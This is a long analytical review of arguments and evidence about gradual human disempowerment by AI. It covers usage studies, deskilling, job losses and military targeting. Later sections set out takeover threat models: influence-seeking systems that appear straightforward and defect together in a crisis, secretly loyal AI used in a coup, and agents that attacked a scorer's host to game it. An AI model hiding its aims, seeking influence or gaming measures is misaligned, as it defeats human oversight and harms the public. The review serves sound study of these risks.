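Ryan Greenblatt extends the point about advice. He supposes that developers have learned how to make an AI system faithfully serve one person without making it much more expensive or less capable. A company director could ask such a system whether a proposed reform would leave the director powerless. If it said yes, the director would vote against the reform. Some people would therefore keep power because they wanted to and had good advice, even without public spirit or agreement between rivals. Like Davidson, Greenblatt thinks this could still leave most people with very little.

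Kulveit doubts that the faithful adviser is the right picture. Companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems, and the systems will serve those institutions' interests. He imagines someone asking an AI system for help and learning that only a massive reform of government will prevent human disempowerment. The system then says it can't advise on anything so destabilising because it works under government oversight, and offers some tips on mental health instead.

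A ministry's AI system might well refuse to help a citizen plan a revolution, but it is less obvious why it would refuse to warn the minister. Greenblatt expects the people who run institutions to insist on honest advice and to keep explicit control, since giving it up would be an obvious mistake. But Davidson describes how even they might end up without honest advice. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because it made their products look bad, and then deceive themselves about having done so. Customers might also prefer systems that flattered them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions.

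The other main reply to Greenblatt is about competition. A defender of the paper imagines two teams of people and AI systems, where whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep the humans in charge. The defender expects team A to win, and its humans to have lost control by then.

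Greenblatt replies that team B gives up almost nothing if AI systems reliably serve their owners. Its AI can compete exactly as team A's does and let the humans decide later what to do with what it wins, so team B's chance of winning is almost 50%.

Greenblatt also calculates team B's chance of winning if it must first make its AI reliable. Suppose that team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead. It stops for one month to work on safety, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which covers two months of the six-month range. Its chance of winning with AI that it controls is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six.

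That is three times worse than one in two, but the loss happens only once. If every new generation of AI required another month's delay, team B would eventually fall behind however large its lead. Greenblatt thinks this is a likely source of the disagreement, since he expects safety work to set a team back once, whereas the paper's defenders expect it to do so repeatedly. Nobody knows yet who is right. He adds that if a team lost because it couldn't align its AI, the cause would be misalignment, and that calling this gradual disempowerment seems wrong.

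Greenblatt also thinks that keeping people alive would take only a tiny part of a much richer economy. That is plausible for the economy as a whole, but individual firms would still have reason to replace people with AI. Suppose a person costs $5,000 a month and an AI system that does the same work costs $1,000. With $10,000 a month, one company employs a person and five AI systems, while another employs ten AI systems. Investors will prefer the second company, however little it would cost society to support the person. Greenblatt accepts that people may lose their jobs this way, but denies that the investors must lose control as well.

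Duvenaud offers an analogy in which faithful advisers fail to protect those they serve. Some monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and a few have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other people in the city care only about growth and security. The representatives can see the danger, but they can't create wealth as freely as people who don't have monkeys to look after, and they gradually become few and powerless. Companies keep bidding for the forest, and the government keeps taxing it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

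The story works much like the example of the workers and their land, and it has the same weak point. It assumes that some of the city's people are independent of the monkeys from the start. The equivalent would be AI systems that own property and answer to no human, which Greenblatt says people would have no reason to create. Duvenaud is not certain that faithful advisers would fail. He thinks that depends on whether groups find it easier or harder to cooperate when all their members become cleverer. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might invent new kinds of threat that make a settlement impossible.

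### What counts as solving alignment

Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly over what "aligned" means. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that alignment would solve the problem if it means that the system carries out what humanity would want after long and informed reflection. No company is close to building a system like that, so assuming one would settle the argument by definition.

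Davidson and Kulveit still disagree after defining "aligned". Even if AI were aligned only in Kulveit's modest sense, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he now worries about AI that seeks power. He also doubts that a middling level of alignment would last, because millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would have years to improve it. They would probably succeed if they were honest, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an AI takeover.

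Davidson describes one way middling alignment might persist. Suppose about twenty companies build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they use more than 99 per cent of the resources they control for things nobody values. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI system's taste in paperclips is as good as anyone else's. Governments can't agree on a halt, because no country will let another inspect its AI closely enough to trust it. Davidson considers this a coherent danger that doesn't require power-seeking, though he thinks changes that large are unlikely.

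Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, so people could put off most of the work until they understand it better. That is sensible if they keep the means to act. But the paper describes people gradually losing those means, and a public that waited for clear proof might find that its strikes and votes no longer had much effect.

### Collapse after many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh also describes a gradual disaster, but hers ends in a collapse. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock that it might once have survived. Her decisive hypothesis covers sudden disasters like the paperclip story.

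Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and criminals can hack household devices, even refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't coordinate because nobody trusts what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

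Many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario come from people who misuse AI or from systems that fail. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, AI displaces people because it works so well. Secure and reliable AI would therefore prevent much of what happens in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it might speed up the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends without a working economy, whereas the economy in Kulveit and colleagues' argument may thrive but no longer serve people.

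Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. This is the weakest part of her argument, since a collapse is existential only if people can never rebuild.

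Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict by arguing that the complexity is a reason to monitor them and run simulations. That may be good policy, but it doesn't yet make the hypothesis very specific. Almost any bad decade would fit its early stages, and she leaves others to work out how much strain a society could bear before the damage became irreversible.

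### Resistance and conflict

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks both of these gradual stories leave out the people who would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that the stories include only feedback that makes matters worse. A thermostat provides the opposite kind by switching off the heat when the temperature rises. Societies have similar feedback when people who are losing out organise to stop what is hurting them.

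English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing a movement of "anti-AI radicals". People could also divide over AI in their personal lives, with some becoming attached to AI companions and others resenting a machine that told them what to do.

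He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate. Early choices may be hard to reverse, as they were with the width of railway tracks. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent, so a few large countries that kept people in charge would prove them wrong.

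Jedlička proposes that fear of advanced AI could transform society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". People who believed that machines were about to surpass them might force governments to halt development, which would prevent the prediction from coming true.

The objection challenges the claims that failures in one system make the others worse and that the process ends in disempowerment, which are two of the six. It doesn't challenge the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and Jedlička's examples support that idea. The writers' strike gave the studios a reason to bargain because they couldn't make new shows without writers. The Luddites had less leverage over employers whose machines could replace them, and Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect.

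Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly, and they expect automated security forces to contain it. That may be true late in the process, but long before then a government would still depend on human police officers, some of whom would have relatives among the protesters. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual stories for many years before unrest broke out, and that governments might suppress it. People would have the best chance of winning while strikes could still stop production, but many might not yet see a reason to strike.

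## What the evidence shows about dependence on AI and loss of human influence

People may have the most leverage while institutions still need them, so it matters how far that need has already shrunk. The evidence comes from private chats, hospitals, hiring and war, and arguments about it often confuse use, dependence and permanent loss of influence. A hospital uses AI when its doctors consult it about scans. It depends on AI if the doctors read scans badly or too slowly whenever the system is down. It has permanently lost influence only if its staff can no longer correct or replace the system and have no realistic way of regaining that ability. A hospital can use AI heavily for years without depending on it, and it can undo most kinds of dependence with some effort.

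### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, and another author, David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

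In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about the forest, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not by itself count as losing influence. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go.

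To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. For instance, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so most of the ratings measure only whether a conversation could disempower the user.

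About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to give the user false beliefs, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, sent them, and returned for more.

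The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people who had adopted false beliefs in about one in 2,100 conversations, and people who had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Several users who had sent messages drafted by Claude immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these last figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. But classifier errors could also make them too high. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce a rate about as high as the one they found for false beliefs. When they compared Opus's severity ratings with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level. That supports the broad pattern, but it doesn't show that such low rates are accurate. The contrast between personal and technical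 conversations is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and said so. People can evidently approve of conversations that mislead them, so a company that trained its models to win approval could make the problem worse without meaning to.

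The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. This suggests that this particular preference model did little to make Claude's answers either more or less disempowering.

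Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, partly because people talked more about risky topics. The share also rose within those topics. It is hard to conclude more than that because people who rate conversations are not typical users. Also, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, which leaves troubling conversations as a larger share of the sample.

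The study measured how people use Claude and found signs of dependence in a small minority. Some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone was still asking such questions a month later, or could have stopped.

They also didn't measure influence over society, though they suggest how the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people, people who work with AI may outcompete people who don't. If their work then reflects the AI's suggestions more than their own values, human influence could shrink even while people still hold every job. This usefully extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is mostly about people losing their places altogether. To test it, researchers would need to compare what people produce at work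 with and without AI, and ask them later which version they stand by.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The simplest way to find out whether people depend on a tool is to take it away. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that came close to doing this with doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to help spot adenomas. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI.

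Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the study is much better evidence that the rate fell than of how far it fell. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

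It is less clear that lost skill caused the drop. The random assignment began only after the AI arrived, so the before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes, such as healthier patients or busier clinics. There is some reason to suspect this, because doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, according to Particle.news' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills*. If the tool helped and nothing else had changed, that figure should have been higher than the 28.4 per cent found before the AI arrived. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors lost less skill than the headline figures suggest.

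Comparing the two groups of patients examined after the AI arrived is fairer, because patients ended up in one or the other by chance. Doctors found adenomas in about 29 more patients per thousand with the AI than without it. The study therefore contains evidence both that AI helps doctors and that they get worse without it. Both may be true, and a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of skill in return for finding more adenomas, provided the AI rarely fails. On these figures, though, doctors using the AI were not yet finding adenomas in more patients than doctors had before it arrived.

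Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established way to prevent it. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors, not patients, to work with or without AI for several months, and then test all the doctors unaided. It would also permanently withdraw AI from the first group and measure how quickly their skills recovered. The Polish study provides some evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show whether the loss is permanent. A few weeks of unaided practice might well reverse it.

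### The jobs that did not appear

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The cause is mostly a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

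The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Other possible causes are that interest rates are higher than before the pandemic and that companies that hired far too many people during it have been shrinking. The estimate also depends on extending an old trend. There are now about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 4.5 per cent below the 33.4 million on the trend line. If annual growth in these jobs would have been about 0.65 percentage points lower after 2019 anyway, the whole gap would disappear. But a slower trend would not as easily explain why the number of white-collar jobs fell while the number of other jobs rose.

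Advertisements for junior jobs are somewhat better evidence about AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level work was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the broader economy. However, that average includes the hiring boom after the pandemic, which may have been largest in the industries that use AI widely.

RAISE US also has partners with a stake in its findings, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate how much work it can do, but also to avoid blame for lost jobs, so it is hard to guess which way their involvement would bias a report.

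In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude to sort 321 occupations by how much of their work involves AI. They then compared how wages and employment changed in the more and less exposed occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the exposed occupations after 2023. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, and the highest-paid showed no significant loss.

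Both reports could be right. Hiring might have slowed across white-collar occupations, whether or not they are exposed to AI, in which case AI is probably not the cause. Or AI might have started to reduce hiring only in 2026, after Edlich and Slok's data end. If Edlich and Slok are right about wages, employers are keeping much of what they gain from AI, which would mean workers were losing bargaining power before they lost their jobs.

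The losses are still tiny compared with the erosion account's forecast that labour's share of output will fall towards zero. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose at least $28 billion in income a year. That averages nearly $5,000 each, a serious loss for someone on a low wage, but the total is only about a thousandth of US output.

The loss of junior jobs could matter beyond the number of jobs lost. Someone who never gets a first job has no employer to bargain with and cannot go on strike. They also miss the training that might let them judge an AI system's work, a concern the jobs report also raises. If companies stopped training accountants for ten years, they would still have experienced ones at the end, but nobody to replace them. But the report's subtitle, as the Burning Glass Institute gives it, also describes AI as "opening new routes between jobs for those who can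 reach them".

So far, these figures describe workers' prospects in a period when companies have adopted AI. They don't measure whether companies could manage without AI, or whether workers have less say in how the economy is run.

### Choosing targets in Iran

Armies have delegated more serious decisions to AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they had struck 13,000 targets after a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

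A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long people spent checking each target, because many teams can work at the same time and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. Investigators would need to know how long each reviewer spent on each target and how often reviewers rejected one.

One of the first day's strikes hit a school in the town of Minab, killing 123 children according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. A Pentagon review reportedly blames the outdated record, reliance on Maven, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

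Much about the strike remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its review by late October, so outsiders couldn't check either account against it.

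Even if Petraeus is right, that doesn't settle much. If the record was wrong and nobody had time to question it, the person who approved the strike had the authority to refuse but no obvious reason to. This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. In Iran, AI may have added speed, which leaves less time for someone to notice that a file is old, and confidence in the system, which may have made it easier to cut the staff responsible for catching such errors.

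Supporters of such systems argue that they make strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the American military's early use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence for this, so the claim remains unproven. Civilian harm rose after AI arrived, but AI may not have caused the increase, since the military could also have changed how often it struck and whom it targeted. An early experiment is also weak evidence about the software of 2026.

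Maven let commanders hit far more targets than before. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The systems find targets efficiently but don't assess whether hitting more of them will win the war. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

The case is strong evidence of AI use and fairly good evidence of dependence on AI, since a campaign at that pace was probably impossible without it. It is not evidence that people have permanently lost influence over the military. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike. Voters also exerted influence. According to O'Connor, even President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in November's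 midterm elections.

Central Command also responded by expanding its use of AI, this time to verify intelligence, which should still worry anyone who takes the erosion account seriously. The expansion may be sensible, because software can compare thousands of old files with new satellite pictures faster than any analyst. But each such repair gives people another system to check, and if they can't keep up with the first, they may not keep up with the second.

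### Measuring whether people can still catch mistakes

The most obvious warning sign, how often people overrule an AI system, is hard to interpret. If reviewers overrule it less each year, the system may be improving, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations. To tell these apart, an organisation can have auditors plant recommendations they know to be wrong among the real ones, count how many the reviewers catch, and correct the rest before they do any harm.

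Suppose an agency's staff review 10,000 AI recommendations a year about who should receive a disability benefit, and auditors plant another 100 that are wrong.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations overruled | 300 | 60 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Real errors, estimated | 375 | 200 |
| Real errors missed, estimated | 75 | 140 |

In the first year, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors. If they also catch 80 per cent of the real ones, the 300 they overruled were out of about 375, and they missed 75. By the third year the AI makes only about 200 errors, but the reviewers catch 30 per cent and miss 140. Although the system has improved a great deal, nearly twice as many people get the wrong decision, and an official who saw only the top row would probably miss the increase.

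The estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers never overrule a correct recommendation. Reviewers who know about the audit may also be more careful for a while. Still, the method would work in many places where people now supervise AI. A military exercise could include a ten-year-old target file, and a hospital could occasionally switch the AI off, as the Polish centres in effect did.

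A falling catch rate would reveal dependence early, while some people still remember how to do the work. The agency's response would then show whether people are losing influence for good. If it hires more reviewers, retrains them or slows down, and the rate recovers, people are still in charge. The danger is greater if managers see the rate falling but can't act because the backlog would become unbearable or nobody is left to train new staff.

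## Whether the two dangers are separate

When people can no longer catch an AI system's mistakes, they may be losing control to that system, to its owners, or to nobody. An AI takeover and a gradual loss of human influence can begin the same way, with companies giving AI more access because it is profitable and officials approving whatever it suggests. The possible outcomes differ in who, if anyone, ends up in control and whether they sought it.

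| Who ends up in control | They sought it | They did not seek it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Sudden AI takeover | Deliberate handover by humans |
| A few humans | Coup aided by AI | Collapse of wages that leaves the owners of AI with nearly everything |
| No one | – | Drift under competition |

The takeover account concerns the top left of the table. The erosion account mostly concerns the bottom right, where firms and governments keep up with their rivals until nobody can change the overall direction. A deliberate handover belongs in the right-hand column because the AI systems receive control without seeking it. If they had spent years manipulating people into giving them control, the same public handover would count as a takeover.

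The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, makes a similar distinction. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast or complex to supervise, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Both terms describe AI that operates outside anyone's control, so neither covers AI that obeys the person in charge of it, such as a robot army that follows a general's every order.

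Sorting dangers by speed does not settle which category the general belongs in either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration as an "accumulative" risk, alongside mass unemployment and enfeeblement, but a coup can concentrate power in an afternoon.

### Getting what you measure

One course of events can pass through several cells of the table. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a slow loss of human influence that can turn abruptly into a takeover. He says this might happen if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend.

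The slow part of Christiano's account starts with the fact that some tasks give quick, measurable results and others don't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works best. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

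Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. There are 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80 per cent of them, so 800 are reported. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and bring the reported figure down to 720. A long reporting form would prevent none, but if only 60 per cent of victims completed it, the figure would fall to 600, so a system that learns by trial and error would choose the form.

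The city could survey residents about how safe they feel, but the system might then learn to reassure them. Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by improving their measures. He expects the corrections to eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so that people use trial and error for that job as well. Countries that slow down fall behind, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

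Investors also lose influence in this story. They own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers learn to make them believe they have had an impact. Davidson hoped that owners would keep their influence. This threatens that hope more directly than falling wages do, because owners can grow richer on paper while losing control.

### When influence-seekers appear

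The abrupt part of Christiano's story requires systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training no matter what goal its developers intended, because scoring well is how it gets influence.

Christiano is alarmed because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which is the familiar argument from instrumental convergence. He also sees reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually, so they might learn roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, and possible, though less likely, that it would nearly always appear despite such an effort.

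An AI system that seeks influence would be hard to remove once present. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, its best strategy is to seem that way. Overseers can catch it only while they understand more than it does. After that, they need other AI systems to help them oversee it, and those systems may seek influence too.

At first such systems would be useful. Now and then one would fail badly; for example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People might deal with these small failures so well that they never got the warning that a medium-sized failure would give. Meanwhile, they would come to rely so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together.

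The change could then be sudden. Suppose a system can keep 10 units of influence by behaving well. If it breaks the rules, it gets 100 units if people can't recover and nothing if they can. Breaking the rules becomes the better choice once the chance that people can't recover exceeds 10 per cent. As dependence slowly raises that chance from 5 to 9 per cent, nobody sees any difference. A war or a serious cyberattack then raises it to 30 per cent, and every system that reasons this way starts breaking the rules at the same time. Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a crisis of this kind.

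Dependence thus creates the opportunity but not the motive. If no system sought influence, the same crisis might still cause terrible damage, but no powerful systems would be working against the recovery. The evidence for the two ingredients is also uneven. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked, which is an extreme case of pursuing a measure instead of what it was meant to represent. Investigators did not find that the agents had a lasting aim of gaining power.

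### Processes that run on whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks looking for a culprit can be misleading. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he compares some social processes to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

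Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that hold back lose business. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin trading mainly with one another, and their workers leave with generous retirement packages. The firms switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need for audits. Because goods are very cheap, courts that judge companies by the benefit to consumers find no harm. People eventually realise that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, but they now depend on the firms and can't stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air.

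Critch retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The story ends the same way each time, because pressure to increase production rewards whoever takes the next step. In another example, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether machines launch the weapons or human officers do under standing orders.

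Even if each AI faithfully serves its owner, the result can be bad for all the owners. This is a reply to the objection that a firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would not use up the air they breathe. Suppose ten people each own a factory. Running a factory at full capacity earns its owner 10 and does 15 worth of damage, shared equally among the ten. Each owner's AI recommends full capacity, since the owner gains 10 and bears only 1.5 of the damage. When all ten follow this advice, each earns 10 and suffers 15 in damage.

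Good advisers would also point out this trap, and the owners could agree on limits, but they would then have to enforce them. In Critch's version with automated banks, countries with looser rules attract the firms and their economies boom, which pushes stricter countries to give way. The least convincing part of the story is the assumption that this would happen even when the owners knew their lives were at stake.

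Critch's examples also extend beyond the bottom right of the table. In his fastest version, automated organisations publish news stories to improve their bargaining position and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. They send armed drones to some heads of state to encourage them to accept a disarmament deal. An organisation that does these things is seeking power, even if competition led it to behave this way.

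David Krueger, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and colleagues, made a similar point in 2026. Among ten ways of describing gradual disempowerment, he included a spectrum with AI suddenly seizing power at one end and people gradually handing it over at the other. In between, people give up control through recklessness or negligence. Krueger cautions that the spectrum may suggest that more of one danger means less of the other. He thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition drives both. In that scenario, people hand over more and more decisions while companies race towards superintelligence and ignore warnings, until one of them builds a system that turns against everyone.

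He compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars per press but has a 1 per cent chance each time of destroying the world. If a hundred people each press it once, the world has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. None of them needs to want a catastrophe, and one person's refusal doesn't protect anyone from the other ninety-nine presses. The comparison explains why companies might use AI they don't trust, but it doesn't show that the real risk per press is close to 1 per cent.

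### Coups with obedient machines

The middle row of the table has received less attention than the other two. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such AI could make a coup easier in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers with robots that obey only one person. A company's leader could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users while working for someone else. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup.

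In the report's fictional example, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, and no outside test detects it. The army buys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. He may not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

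To an army, a secretly loyal tank is much like the misaligned system of the takeover account. Both behave well in tests, hide their real aims and act when they can win, but a person chose the tank's aim. The coup report describes the two threats as closely analogous, and many of the same precautions, such as searching AI systems for hidden aims, would help against both.

An attempted coup could also open the way for an AI takeover. A comment on the report points out that most people would oppose the plotter, who therefore couldn't use them to watch the AI. This would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take control. If it let the plotter rule for a time because a human leader was useful in foreign affairs, the plotter would believe they controlled the country (the middle row of the table) when the AI did (the top row).

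Readers of *AI-enabled coups* also disagreed about whether a human coup might be the lesser evil. Suppose an AI takeover had a 20 per cent chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future. Replacing that risk with a human dictatorship that was certain to happen, but would destroy only 10 per cent of that value, would halve the expected loss.

The reply is that coups succeed mainly where AI obeys its masters, and an AI takeover was already unlikely in those cases. If the chance of a takeover was only 2 per cent, the coup loses 10 per cent of the future's value to save 2 per cent. This reply seems right, but it assumes that obedience during the coup is good evidence of obedience later. The 10 per cent figure is also disputable, and Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover.

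### States that no longer need their citizens

A few people could end up in control without planning a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the comparison with oil states to public services such as schools. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers produce more to tax. If AI did those workers' jobs, parents might still want human teachers, but governments would have less reason to pay for them.

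Oil states differ widely in how well they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, then had one ruler for decades, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the money.

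Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to spend on welfare when they think their survival in power depends on it. Oman's sultan took over in 1970 during an armed rebellion, which gave him a strong reason to win people over. The comparison with AI is less reassuring than Oman's success suggests, because automated police and soldiers would make rebellion less of a threat. Drago and Laine add that oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil, unlike AI, runs out.

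They would also take it as a warning sign that the curse was taking hold if governments came to depend on AI companies for as much of their revenue as Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, while taxes on all companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. The measure is useful but incomplete, since Norway depends on oil and is still a democracy.

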